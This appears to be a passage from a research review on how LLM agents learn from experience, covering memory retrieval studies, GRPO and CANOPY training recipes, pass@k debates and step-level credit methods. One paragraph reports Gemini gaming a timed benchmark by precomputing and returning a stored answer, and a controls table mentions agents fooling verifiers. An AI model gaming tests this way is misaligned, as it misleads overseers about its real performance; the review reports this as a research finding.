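Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of TQG-Exp one after another. The largest drop came when they replaced the quality score with the bare outcome, which lowered DeepSeek's success on unfamiliar ALFWorld rooms from 89.8% to 79.4%. When they then ignored the utilities and retrieved by similarity alone, success rose to 83.1%. Utilities learned from bare outcomes were therefore worse than no utilities for DeepSeek, although they helped Qwen by about four points. Replacing the quality score affects more than the utilities, since TQG-Exp also uses the score to choose which trajectories to learn from.

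This seems inconsistent with the results for MemRL. It learns its utilities only from whether tasks succeed or fail, and it reached 90.3% with the same model in the same rooms. The kind of text that goes into the prompt may matter more than the rule for ranking it.

### A driving experiment with irrelevant text as a control

In all of these comparisons, researchers build a memory and test the result. Studies rarely check how different the result would have been if the agent had collected other experiences, or if the prompt had contained other text of the same length. Jia and Li (2026) tested both in *When Does Experience Memory Help Closed-Loop LLM Driving Agents?*, using an agent that drives a simulated car. Once per second, the agent reads a description of the traffic and chooses an action such as changing lane or slowing down. In the main test, it must get past a point where other traffic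 merges onto the road.

Jia and Li tested two memories that retrieve past situations. One is their re-implementation of DiLu, a published method that stores scenes as text and reflects on crashes. The other is their own design, TG-Mem, which stores how vehicles' positions change over time. The agent first drove eight warm-up episodes to fill its memory. Jia and Li then froze the memory and ran 100 test episodes. Without memory, the agent avoided a collision in 51% of the test episodes.

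With the first pool of warm-up episodes, the DiLu version avoided collisions in 67% of test episodes and TG-Mem in 66%, about 15 points better than with no memory. Many studies would have reported only this result. Jia and Li repeated the procedure with nine more pools of eight episodes, and the DiLu version then avoided collisions in 11% to 37% of test episodes and TG-Mem in 8% to 48%. Both memories did better than no memory in only one of the ten pools, and on average they lowered the collision-free rate by about 20 points (95% interval roughly 10 to 30).

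As a second control, Jia and Li replaced the memory with irrelevant text of the same length as TG-Mem's and told the agent it could ignore the text. The agent avoided collisions in 80% of episodes, significantly more than with either memory, even in the memories' best pool. With three other filler texts, the rate was between 59% and 73%, about the same as with the memories in that pool. The first filler seems to have worked by making the agent more cautious. The agent chose to slow down in 45% of its early actions, compared with 33% without the filler.

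If caution was what mattered, the agent shouldn't have needed a memory to learn it. Jia and Li tested this with a 15-token instruction to drive defensively and slow down when unsure. With that instruction, the agent avoided collisions in 98% of episodes, the same rate as a simple script that always slowed down.

They also tested a short list of ExpeL-style rules that a model wrote from each pool. These rules did not reliably solve the problem of unlucky experience. With them, the agent scored 97% or 98% for the first five pools, but 98%, 33%, 3%, 78% and 23% for five new ones. The scores followed the share of early actions in which the agent slowed down, so the model seems to have extracted a general disposition, cautious or bold, from each pool and applied it everywhere.

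The collision-free rate is an incomplete measure of good driving, and the filler does much worse on a stricter one. Jia and Li also counted the episodes in which the agent avoided a collision, finished in time and averaged at least 90% of the memory-free agent's speed. On this measure, the DiLu version scored 67% with the first pool, compared with 40% for no memory, 29% for the irrelevant filler text and 0% for the rules. With that one pool, the agent learned something from the memory that it didn't get from filler.

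These results come from one simulator, and the decisive comparisons all used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. With a stronger model, Llama 3.3 70B, every method avoided collisions in at least 90% of episodes, which left little room for any memory to help. The effect also depended on how often the agent made decisions. In a small exploratory test, the DiLu version gained 40 points when the agent made one decision every two seconds but lost 30 points when it made three per second.

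The results also don't measure how well the published driving systems work, because Jia and Li had to write their own versions. An early, faulty version of DiLu scored only 37.5%, which would have made TG-Mem look far better than it was.

Eight episodes is also very little experience. The DiLu version scored 67% and 28% in two pools with eight episodes, and 54% and 60% with 40. The larger pools gave steadier results, but neither differed significantly from no memory. ReasoningBank and TQG-Exp learn from far more attempts, so luck in what the agent collects may matter less for them. Their published results can't show whether it does, because three test attempts per task measure variation in the agent's behaviour, not in the contents of its store.

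### When reuse helps and when it misleads

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, studied agents on much longer tasks, in which they spend hours improving a piece of software or a machine-learning model. Each result gets a score between 0 and 1. To measure the value of experience within a task, they stopped the agent about halfway, kept its current solution, and erased its conversation history, its notes and even the comments in its code. They compared the next version it produced with the one it produced when it kept everything. Both agents started from the same solution, so only the experience differed. Keeping the experience raised the average score for six of the seven models by between 0.04 and 0.15, and lowered it for the seventh by 0.01.

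Carrying lessons to other tasks had less consistent effects. Each model wrote lessons from its best attempt at one of four source tasks and used them on related tasks, 19 in all. DeepSeek-V4-Pro improved by 0.093 and GPT-5.5 by 0.063, while Claude Opus 4.7 barely changed and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell by 0.017. Li and colleagues chose the 19 tasks partly because the models' earlier attempts at them had left room for improvement, and used those attempts as the baseline. Some of the gains may therefore be regression to the mean, since a model that was unlucky the first time will tend to do better on a second try even without lessons. But regression can't easily explain why the models differed so much.

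DeepSeek's lessons described a way of working, which was to check the task's constraints, verify results and undo changes that made things worse. Without these lessons, 13 of its 57 attempts scored zero, and with them none did. Opus had learned a more specific technique on its source task, which was to save time by storing and reusing earlier results. It spent six rounds applying this to a new problem without checking whether the technique suited it. Nearly every input was different, so there was almost nothing to reuse.

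Gemini had learned to cheat by computing an answer during the warm-up period and returning the stored answer when the timer was running. This raised its best score on that task by 0.62 without making the program any faster, so the lesson would have looked very successful if judged by outcomes alone.

Written lessons worked better than access to the full files of the source task for all three models that Li and colleagues tested. This seems to contradict the good results for complete trajectories on WebShop, but the difference may be due to the tasks. An hours-long project leaves many files that mostly don't apply elsewhere, whereas a shopping trajectory is short and the next one may look almost the same.

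Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026) show in *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* that examples help much more when they come from the same types of task. As examples, they gave a small model, Ministral 3 8B, whole trajectories from a scripted expert, not its own attempts. On ALFWorld, its success rate rose from 4.5% with no examples to 64.2% with four. When they tested it on harder types of task, it solved 63% with four examples of those types, but 7% with four examples of only easier types. Adding more examples kept helping on ALFWorld, unlike in ReasoningBank, but on ScienceWorld the gains mostly stopped after two.

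Ferraz and colleagues also tested a version of the model that they had trained to use retrieved trajectories. It attempted each hard task twice, the second time with its first attempt in the prompt. On ALFWorld, all 61 first attempts failed, but including them in the prompt substantially improved the second attempts. On ScienceWorld, doing so made the second attempts worse.

The same lesson can also help on some types of task and hurt on others. *Not All Skills Help* found that this happened routinely, by hiding individual lessons at random and comparing the agent's success with and without each one. A single utility value per memory, like the one in MemRL, would average the two effects.

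Research on "skills", packages of instructions that people or models write for agents to load, supports the same conclusion. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) traces each of 125 failed tasks to a particular skill by finding a run that succeeded without that skill or with a similar one. Obviously irrelevant skills rarely caused the failure. More often, a skill that looked relevant led the agent to omit something the task required or build it incorrectly. This is a problem for retrieval by similarity, because it selects text that looks relevant.

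Bad advice may harm weaker models more. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) tested agents that had only general-purpose skills to choose from. Claude still did 3.0 points better than without skills, while Kimi did 2.0 points worse and Qwen 0.8 points worse. Those losses are small, but the pattern fits the idea that stronger models are better at ignoring bad advice.

### Controls for a claim of learning

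An agent that does better with a memory than without one has not necessarily learned from its past attempts. The table lists other explanations and the comparison that would test each.

| Other explanation | Comparison needed |
|---|---|
| The agent had more attempts or more computation | Memory-free attempts with the same number of tokens |
| The prompt was longer | Irrelevant text of the same length |
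| The agent became generally more careful | A one-sentence instruction to be careful |
| The agent happened to collect good experiences | Several stores, each built from different episodes |
| The stored tasks were nearly the same as the test tasks | Test tasks of a type missing from the store |
| The agent was always going to improve on a second try | New baseline attempts, made after choosing the tasks |
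| The competing method was badly implemented | A check that it reproduces its published results |
| The agent found a way to fool the verifier | A reading of the successful trajectories |

A developer who only wants a better agent can skip some of these tests. If irrelevant text or a one-line instruction raises the success rate, that is useful to know, and either one requires far fewer resources than a memory. But a researcher who claims the agent learned from experience has to show that the content of the experience mattered. The most direct test is to replace it with content from other episodes or with filler.

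To measure the effect of individual memories, a study needs to hide each one at random in some episodes and compare the results separately for each type of task. TQG-Exp makes a similar comparison with paired rollouts, but it adds or removes all the retrieved memories together.

These controls are probably rare partly because they take so much compute. ReasoningBank builds its store as it works through the tasks, so a different order would produce different lessons. Running the 684 WebArena tasks in ten different orders, to measure how much of one gain was luck, would take 6,840 episodes per model. At about 53,000 tokens per episode, that is about 360 million tokens.

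## Training the model on outcomes alone

Unlike a lesson memory, training changes the policy. The simplest training methods use only the agent's own actions and the outcome of each episode, without scores for individual steps or model-written explanations of what went wrong.

### Imitating the successes

One such method is to run the agent many times, discard the failed runs, and train the model to produce the actions in the successful ones. Developers often call this rejection sampling. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, calls the general idea *success conditioning*, because the new policy acts as the old one did in successful episodes.

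Bayes' rule shows what perfect imitation would produce. Let π₀ be the old policy, V(h) its chance of success from history h, and Q(h, a) its chance of success if it takes action a next. The new policy is

π₊(a | h) = π₀(a | h) × Q(h, a) / V(h)

An action therefore becomes more probable if it leads to success more often than average. Suppose the agent in the kitchen opens cabinet 3 half the times it reaches it. It succeeds 70% of the time after opening the cabinet and 30% of the time after walking away, so its average chance of success from that point is 50%. The new policy opens the cabinet with probability 0.5 × 0.7 / 0.5 = 0.7. If the agent's later behavior stays the same, its chance of success from that point rises to 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%.

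Russo proves that this procedure solves a *trust-region* problem: it finds the policy with the largest expected improvement that stays within a certain distance of the old one. The distance is the chi-squared divergence, which is the average of

(π(a | h) / π₀(a | h) − 1)²

over the old policy's actions. The developer doesn't choose the limit on this distance. It equals the *action-influence*, which is the variance of Q over the old policy's actions divided by V², added up over the points that successful trajectories pass through. The policy can therefore change more if the agent's choices have more effect on success.

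At every point, the relative improvement, the distance moved and the action-influence are equal. At cabinet 3, all three are 0.16. The chance of success rises from 50% to 58%, a relative improvement of 0.08/0.5 = 0.16. The probability of each action changes by 40%, so the distance moved is 0.4² = 0.16. The variance of Q is 0.04, so the action-influence is 0.04/0.5² = 0.16.

Exact success conditioning therefore cannot lower the success rate, but it may barely raise it. In one of Russo's examples, the agent chooses at random between two actions that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. Imitating the successes makes it choose the better action 50.5% of the time, which raises its success rate from 50% to 50.005%, only 1% of the possible gain. Long episodes may often resemble this example, because one action out of forty usually changes the chance of success very little.

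The guarantee assumes perfect imitation and unlimited data. If the environment is random, successful trajectories also contain lucky events that the agent can't reproduce by copying the actions. Developers can also go wrong when deciding which partial scores count as success. Russo shows that counting only fairly high scores as successes can speed up improvement, but that a very high threshold favours actions with erratic results over reliably good ones.

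*Trial and Error* (2024) is an early example of a method that also trains on failures. Song, Yin and colleagues first trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to imitate expert trajectories, then let it attempt each training task. When it did worse than the expert, they trained it to make the expert's trajectory more probable relative to its own. On unfamiliar kinds of ScienceWorld tasks, the average reward rose from 53.0 with imitation alone to 65.0 with this further training. Adding the model's own successes to the imitation data instead gave only 54.3.

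Reinforcement learning looked unreliable in the same experiments. PPO, a standard algorithm that trains directly on rewards, reduced the average reward on unfamiliar ALFWorld rooms from 67.2 to 29.1. Song and colleagues attributed the drop to PPO's instability, especially when the only reward is a 1 or a 0.

### How GRPO turns outcomes into updates

Imitation is more closely related to reinforcement learning than it looks. Most reinforcement learning for language models is based on the *policy gradient*, the change to the weights that raises the expected reward fastest. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives it from the probability of a trajectory, which is the probability of each action multiplied by the probability of each reply from the environment. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

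log P(trajectory) = Σ log π(a_t | h_t) + terms for the environment

The environment's terms don't depend on the model's weights, so they drop out, and the learner doesn't need to know how the environment works. If R is the outcome and ∇ means "the change to the weights that increases this fastest", the gradient is the average over trajectories of

R × Σ ∇ log π(a_t | h_t)

When success is scored 1 and failure 0, failed episodes contribute nothing to the update and every action in a successful episode is reinforced equally, so the model is learning to imitate its successes. Russo shows that if the agent collects new episodes after every update, training on outcomes and imitating successes change the weights in the same direction and differ only in the size of the step.

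This estimate is noisy when it comes from a small sample. Subtracting a *baseline*, such as the average reward, reduces the noise. Lambert shows that this leaves the expected update unchanged as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the action. After the subtraction, failures have negative values, so training makes their actions less probable.

GRPO takes its baseline from a group of n rollouts of the same task. The advantage of rollout i is

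A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If k of the n rollouts succeed, the mean is k/n and the standard deviation is √(k(n − k))/n. The advantage is then √((n − k)/k) for each success and −√(k/(n − k)) for each failure. With one success in a group of 8, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331. The success gets (1 − 0.125)/0.331 = +2.65, and each failure gets (0 − 0.125)/0.331 = −0.38.

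| Successes in a group of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

GRPO gives every action in a rollout that rollout's advantage, so a pointless second search of the drawers in the one successful rollout also gets +2.65. It relies on averaging over many rollouts to correct this, since pointless searches should occur in failures at least as often as in successes. PPO instead trains a second network to predict the reward at each point, so different words can get different advantages. Other methods assign credit to individual steps without one.

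Dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages most in groups where nearly all rollouts had the same outcome. LOOP, an earlier method for training agents on AppWorld, omits the division and compares each rollout with the average of the others, so in a group of 8 with one success, the success gets an advantage of +1 and each failure gets −0.14. *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents* (2025), which introduced LOOP, reports that adding the division lowered the result by 9 percentage points.

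### When every rollout fails

When the rollouts in a group all fail or all succeed, every reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task at that step.

The problem isn't specific to GRPO. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2024) prove in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* that the expected update for a prompt shrinks towards zero as the standard deviation of the prompt's reward approaches zero, even if the average reward is poor. Their upper bound on the size of the update is proportional to the standard deviation to the power 2/3. For a success rate of p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so lowering the success rate from 5% to 0.005% shrinks the bound about tenfold.

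In experiments on text generation with small models, a higher learning rate did not solve the problem, but some initial training on worked examples did. On some datasets, examples for 1% of the prompts were enough to reach 96% of the reward achieved with the full set.

For GRPO, what matters is how often a group contains both successes and failures. If each rollout succeeds independently with probability p, all n succeed with probability pⁿ and all n fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of a mixed group is therefore

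1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a hard task with p = 0.05, the chance that all 8 rollouts fail is 0.95⁸ = 66%, which leaves a 34% chance of a mixed group. With 32 rollouts, that chance rises to 81%.

| Success rate | Mixed groups, n = 8 | Mixed groups, n = 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 3% |
| 1% | 8% | 28% |
| 5% | 34% | 81% |
| 50% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 95% | 34% | 81% |

Larger groups also make the updates depend less on a single lucky rollout. At a 5% success rate, 83% of the mixed groups of 8 contain exactly one success, compared with 40% of the mixed groups of 32.

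However, a larger group doesn't produce more successes per rollout. Four groups of 8 together have the same 81% chance of containing at least one success as one group of 32. To show that group size itself matters, an experiment has to keep the total number of rollouts the same.

### CANOPY's recipe

The main evidence that outcomes alone can be enough comes from CANOPY, which Pu and colleagues published in September 2026. They argue that training on outcomes has a reputation for reaching a ceiling because of two common practices. Small groups give no signal on hard tasks, and repeated training on the same few tasks makes the policy drift towards a narrow set of habits. Their recipe uses known techniques against each problem:

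- The agent makes 32 attempts at each training task per step.
- The training set keeps the hardest tasks.
- The reward is 1 only if every check passes, and 0 otherwise.
- The model can write as much as it likes in one turn, within a limit for the whole episode.
- Each batch of rollouts supports one update, and then the program discards it.
- A small penalty, called a KL penalty, discourages the model from moving away from the starting model's probabilities.
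- Every token the agent writes has equal weight in the update.

The last item differs from the original GRPO, which first averages within each trajectory, so a token in a 20,000-token trajectory counts a tenth as much as one in a 2,000-token trajectory. Pu and colleagues worry that this gives too little weight to the long episodes in which an agent makes a mistake and recovers.

Qwen3-14B, an open model, was trained for 90 steps on AppWorld's 90 training tasks. The agent attempted each task 2,880 times, producing 259,200 trajectories that averaged about 42 turns each. Training took 42 hours on 64 GPUs.

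Pu and colleagues limited episodes to 50 turns during training. For the final tests, they allowed 100 turns and nearly twice as much text per episode. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over four runs. Test-Normal has 168 tasks, and Test-Challenge has 417, some of which involve applications that do not appear in training.

| Model | Test-Normal | Test-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
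| Starting model, 100 turns | 32.4 | 19.7 |
| CANOPY, 50 turns | 79.5 | 54.6 |
| CANOPY, 100 turns | 83.2 | 66.1 |

Most of the gain came from training. The extra turns alone raised the starting model's score on Test-Normal from 22.8% to 32.4%, 47 points below the trained model with 50 turns. The improvement on Test-Challenge suggests that much of what the model learned carries over to unfamiliar applications.

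A single run of the trained model scored 86.9% on Test-Normal and 67.6% on Test-Challenge, and topped the AppWorld leaderboard in February 2026. The four-run averages are probably better estimates of its ability. LOOP had scored 72.6% and 47.2% with a larger but older model, so the difference can't be credited to the training recipe alone. A method built around Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 89.3% on Test-Normal without training the model.

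Pu and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-9B to repair software, using 5,639 tasks from 1,667 projects. They excluded every project in SWE-bench Verified so that the model wouldn't be tested on code it had practised on. Its success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 31.3% to 47.9% with the episode-length limits used in training, and to 50.2% with higher limits.

The software recipe differed in three ways. Groups had 16 rollouts because episodes used more resources, the KL penalty was 100 times as strong, and the reward had a third value, −0.2, for attempts that crashed, timed out or produced no testable edit. A group in which every attempt fails can therefore contain both 0s and −0.2s, which gives non-zero advantages, so the model can learn to produce a testable edit before it fixes a bug. The result still shows that one score per episode can be enough, but it's weaker evidence that scoring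 only success and failure is enough.

### What the ablations show

To find out which parts of the recipe matter, Pu and colleagues retrained the AppWorld agent, changing one setting at a time. The table gives Test-Normal scores with 50 turns. Entropy measures how varied the model's word choices still are at the end of training.

| Version | Score | Change | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 79.5 | – | 0.217 |
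| Partial-credit reward | 77.7 | −1.8 | 0.194 |
| Averaging within each trajectory first | 74.1 | −5.4 | 0.140 |
| Without the hardest tasks | 73.5 | −6.0 | 0.093 |
| Without the KL penalty | 72.5 | −7.0 | 0.038 |
| Groups of 8 | 63.1 | −16.4 | 0.156 |
| Two updates per batch | 62.1 | −17.4 | 0.036 |

Pu and colleagues trained each version only once. They estimate that randomness in the test attempts alone gives each score a standard error of about half a point, but nobody knows how much the scores would vary if they repeated the training. They treat the 1.8-point loss from partial credit as only suggestive. The two largest losses are less likely to be due to chance, but their causes are uncertain.

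The version with groups of 8 trained on a quarter as many rollouts, 64,800 instead of 259,200. Some of the 16.4-point difference may reflect less training rather than smaller groups. Running groups of 8 for four times as many steps would help separate these effects. Pu and colleagues did not run this test, which they call the most important open check on their central claim.

The version with two updates per batch trained the model on half of the rollouts and then on the other half, so the second update used rollouts from a slightly older policy. But this version also made twice as many updates, each from half as much data, and the measured difference between the old and new policies was tiny. The 17.4-point loss therefore doesn't show that slightly outdated rollouts are harmful in themselves.

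The entropy measurements give some support to the idea of drift. Except for the version with groups of 8, the versions rank in the same order by entropy as by score. Without the KL penalty, entropy collapsed after about step 70 and the score on a separate set of development tasks stalled, while the full recipe kept improving. With groups of 8, entropy stayed fairly high but the score was poor, which fits the claim that small groups cause a different problem. By the end, all the versions earned at least 93% of the possible reward on the training tasks, so they differed mainly in how well they handled new tasks.

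The hardest training tasks kept producing mixed groups after the agent had mastered the easier ones, which may explain why removing the hard tasks lowered performance by 6 points. The small effect of partial credit suggests that, with groups of 32, the agent succeeds often enough to learn from the outcome alone. This result doesn't show that partial credit is useless with small groups, because no version combined the two.

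### Excluding failures the agent didn't cause

An AppWorld agent runs its own code on a server, which sometimes crashes. If the program records a crash as a failure, training penalises actions that may have been fine. For example, if seven of eight rollouts succeed and the eighth scores 0 because the server crashed, the eighth gets an advantage of −2.65, and training strongly discourages every action in it.

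CANOPY's program *quarantines* such episodes, meaning that it removes them before computing the group's mean and standard deviation and leaves them out of the update. In the example, the seven remaining rollouts all succeeded, so every advantage is zero and the crash does not distort the update. If the program removed the crashed episode only after computing the advantages, each success would still have an advantage of +0.38.

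The program still gives the agent a 0 if the agent caused the failure, for example by writing an infinite loop or using up its own memory allowance. The server has to determine which side caused the failure, and it can be wrong. If it records a crash that the agent caused as a server fault, the agent doesn't get the 0 it should have received.

Pu and colleagues report that similar training runs levelled off at about 47% before they stabilised the server, and that comparable recipes reached 73–74% afterwards. That difference is larger than the effect of any change in the ablation table. It combines the effects of fewer false failures and fewer lost episodes, and they kept no count of quarantined episodes, so the effect of the quarantine alone is unknown.

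*Search More, Think Less* (2026), which trains agents to search the web, also excludes episodes with connection timeouts or server errors. Unlike CANOPY, it excludes some episodes that run too long or reach the turn limit. This makes training more stable, but it also means that an agent receives no direct penalty for searching aimlessly until its turns run out.

### Why LOOP dropped the hardest tasks

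In LOOP, the agent attempted each task six times, and the reward for each attempt was the fraction of checks it passed. *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents* reports that including the hardest AppWorld tasks made the agent worse, so LOOP's training excluded them. CANOPY's agent, however, did worse when the hardest tasks were left out.

Pu and colleagues attribute the disagreement to group size. At a success rate of 5%, only 26% of groups of six contain both a success and a failure, and most of those contain a single lucky success. Dividing by the standard deviation then amplifies that success.

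This explanation fits LOOP imperfectly. Because LOOP gave partial credit, six failed attempts that passed different numbers of checks still produced non-zero advantages. LOOP also didn't divide by the standard deviation. Its problem on hard tasks may have been the misleading signal that partial credit can give, rather than no signal. The two studies also used different starting models. Testing the explanation would require training one model with and without the hardest tasks, at both group sizes and with both kinds of reward.

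### New abilities or more reliable old ones

A model's success rate can rise because it has learned to do something new, or because it now reliably does what it could already do sometimes. To distinguish the two, researchers use *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after training on outcomes, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the starting models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a starting model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did.

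Training can raise a model's average success on one attempt while lowering its pass@256, the share of problems it solves at least once in 256 attempts. Suppose a starting model solves problem A on 20% of attempts and problem B on 2%. After training, it solves A on 90% of attempts and never solves B. Its average success on one attempt has risen from 11% to 45%, but its pass@256 has fallen from nearly 100% to 50%.

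Yue and colleagues found that, on a set of competition problems, the starting model could already solve almost all the problems that the trained model could, and that it gave the trained model's solutions a high probability. They conclude that training mostly redistributes probability among solutions the model could already produce. The six algorithms they tested gave similar results. Training on solutions from a stronger model, however, did expand the set of problems a model could solve.

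CANOPY's results seem to contradict this. The trained model completed 86.9% of Test-Normal tasks in a single run, while the starting model completed 58.9% at least once in four runs. On Test-Challenge, the figures were 67.6% and 37.7%. Pu and colleagues infer that training gave the model abilities that repeated sampling from the starting model cannot produce.

Four attempts are too few to support that conclusion. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, the starting models often needed tens or hundreds of attempts to catch up with the trained ones. *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents* reports that LOOP's starting model could solve 87 of AppWorld's 90 training tasks given enough attempts. CANOPY started from a different model, and the test tasks may be harder, but this result suggests that an untrained agent's pass@k on AppWorld can become very high as k grows. Running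 CANOPY's starting model a few hundred times on each test task would give a much better comparison.

The two studies also differ on what keeps a model's range broad. When Yue and colleagues raised the number of rollouts per problem from 8 to 32, pass@k improved only slightly, and the starting model still overtook the trained one. They found that adding a KL penalty barely changed single-attempt accuracy but greatly lowered pass@128, whereas in CANOPY the penalty preserved entropy and raised the score. This may be partly because CANOPY went through the same 90 tasks 90 times, which gives the policy more opportunity to narrow.

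In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and Zheng (2026) object to using pass@k in this way. They argue that a starting model sometimes guesses the right answer after faulty reasoning, and that training promotes correct reasoning and reduces such guesses. When they revisited the pass@k experiments, they found that training can extend the range of problems a model solves.

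Lucky guesses probably don't explain all of Yue and colleagues' results. They read the starting model's solutions to 25 school-level problems that it rarely got right and found at least one correct chain of reasoning for 24 of them. The pattern also appeared in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test. AppWorld's checks are similarly hard to pass by guessing.

Part of the dispute depends on what counts as a new ability, especially in long tasks. On the 20-step lock, an agent that picks the right action 70% of the time at each step has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. If training raises the 70% to 99%, the agent succeeds on 82% of single attempts. By the pass@256 test, the agent has gained a new ability, even though the right action was already its most likely choice at every step before training.

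Success conditioning also leaves an action with zero probability at zero, as the formula for π₊ shows, and a very rare action can remain rare for many rounds. New behaviour has to come from combining existing actions more reliably, or from weight changes made while training on one task that also affect behaviour on others.

*Learning Agentic Policy from Action Guidance* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that larger groups of attempts can't help when the agent has no realistic route to success. Its evidence includes web-search tasks on which an agent failed all 32 attempts, even when it started partway along a route that led to the answer. However, an agent with a 1% chance of success on each attempt would have a 72% chance of failing all 32, so some of these tasks may only have needed more attempts.

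The ActGuide-RL method uses known solutions as well as outcomes. If every rollout in a group fails, the program adds the first few actions of a known solution to the prompt as a hint, and searches for the shortest hint that leads to a success. It then trains the model to act the same way without the hint. On GAIA, a set of questions that require web research, training on outcomes alone raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 15.5% to 25.2%, and training with hints raised it to 35.9%. For Qwen2.5-7B, training on outcomes alone lowered accuracy from 22.3% to 11.7%, while training with hints raised it to 25.2%.

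## Training with credit assigned to individual steps

GRPO gives every action in a rollout the same advantage. To separate useful actions from wasted ones, many researchers also use the outcomes to score each step. They usually add this score to the GRPO advantage instead of replacing the advantage, because the outcome more reliably shows whether the whole attempt worked.

### Comparing actions taken from the same state

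When two rollouts reach the same state and take different actions there, what happens next gives some evidence about which action was better. Restoring a state and trying several actions from it produces such comparisons, but takes many extra runs. GiGPO, the method Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025) describe in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, finds them in rollouts the agent has already made. It takes a group of rollouts of one task, looks for states that occur more than once, whether in the same rollout or in different ones, and compares all the actions the agent took from each of those states.

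If a rollout has T actions, the return of action t is

R_t = γ^(T − t) × outcome

where γ is slightly below 1. A quick success therefore gives a higher return than a slow one, and a failure gives 0. The step advantage A_S is this return minus the average return of all actions taken from the same state, divided by their standard deviation. GiGPO adds it to the episode advantage A_E, which is the ordinary GRPO advantage:

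A = A_E + ω × A_S

Feng and colleagues set ω to 1.

Suppose four rollouts of the kitchen task each pass once through the state in which the agent stands at the closed cabinet 3. There is a mug in the cabinet and another in the microwave. In rollout A, the agent opens the cabinet and succeeds five actions later. In B, it walks away, finds the other mug and succeeds 15 actions later. In C, it opens the cabinet but forgets to clean the mug, and fails. In D, it walks away and fails. With γ = 0.95, the scores for the action at cabinet 3 are:

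| Rollout | Action | Return | Episode advantage | Step advantage | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Open | 0.95⁵ = 0.77 | +1 | +1.42 | +2.42 |
| B | Walk away | 0.95¹⁵ = 0.46 | +1 | +0.47 | +1.47 |
| C | Open | 0 | −1 | −0.94 | −1.94 |
| D | Walk away | 0 | −1 | −0.94 | −1.94 |

Under GRPO alone, opening and walking away both average 0. With the step advantage, opening averages +0.24 and walking away −0.24, so training will favour opening. Each action led to one success and one failure, so opening is favoured only because its success came sooner. Without discounting (γ = 1), the step advantage would equal the episode advantage here and add nothing. It would still add something if the group also contained rollouts that never reached cabinet 3, because GRPO would compare rollouts A, B, C and D with those as well, whereas GiGPO's step term would compare the four only with each other.

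Rollout C shows a weakness of the method. The agent was right to open the cabinet, but the action gets the same −1.94 as walking away in D, because GiGPO scores each action by what happened afterwards in that one rollout.

Feng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, using groups of eight rollouts and three training runs per setting. GiGPO beat GRPO by 13 to 14 percentage points on ALFWorld and by 7 to 8 on WebShop. Without the division by the standard deviation, the WebShop gains were 9 to 11 points. Removing either the episode term or the step term lowered the success rate. The extra calculations took about half a second of a training step of roughly six minutes.

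GiGPO depends on states recurring. In ALFWorld, more than 65% of the distinct states in a group occurred at least twice, partly because a poorly trained agent keeps returning to the same states. A live website, however, may never show exactly the same page twice. If no state recurs, the step advantage is zero and GiGPO becomes GRPO. GiGPO can also match states that differ in important ways. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that it matches observations without considering the history that led to them. An agent that reaches cabinet 3 with 25 actions left has a better chance of success than one with two left, but GiGPO treats both as being in the same state.

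### Reasoning backwards from success

*Hindsight credit assignment* measures how much more probable an action becomes once we know that the episode succeeded. The ratio is

ρ = h(a | s, success) / π(a | s)

where h is the probability that the agent took action a in state s, given that it later succeeded. By Bayes' rule, ρ also equals the chance of success after taking a, divided by the chance of success from s on average. Success conditioning multiplies the probability of each action by this same ratio. In the example of that method, where opening cabinet 3 led to success 70% of the time against an average of 50%, the ratio is 1.4 for opening it and 0.6 for walking away.

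Estimating h for a language model is hard because a response can be worded in endless ways, few of which recur. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates it with the agent's own model. The method, HCAPO, adds the successful result to the prompt and calculates the probability the model now assigns to each action the agent took. The hindsight score is an average probability per token, so long actions don't automatically score lower. This step only processes existing text, and it took 8.3% of the training time.

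HCAPO divides this score by the average hindsight score of all the actions in the trajectory instead of by the action's original probability, which can reverse the ranking of actions. Suppose a crucial action's probability rises from 10% to 30% once the outcome is known, while a routine action's stays at 90%. The true ratios are 3 and 1, but if the trajectory's average hindsight score is 60%, HCAPO gives 0.5 and 1.5 (before it limits extreme values). Tan and colleagues treat the average as a stand-in for the original probability, but it averages over different actions, not over different outcomes for one action, so the method may partly reward predictable behaviour.

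HCAPO then multiplies the ratio by the discounted outcome, so every action in a failed rollout gets 0. It therefore can't credit the agent for opening the cabinet in rollout C. Its success rates were close to GiGPO's. On WebShop, agents trained with HCAPO finished in about 5.8 steps, compared with 7.8 for GRPO, which suggests they learned to skip some useless actions.

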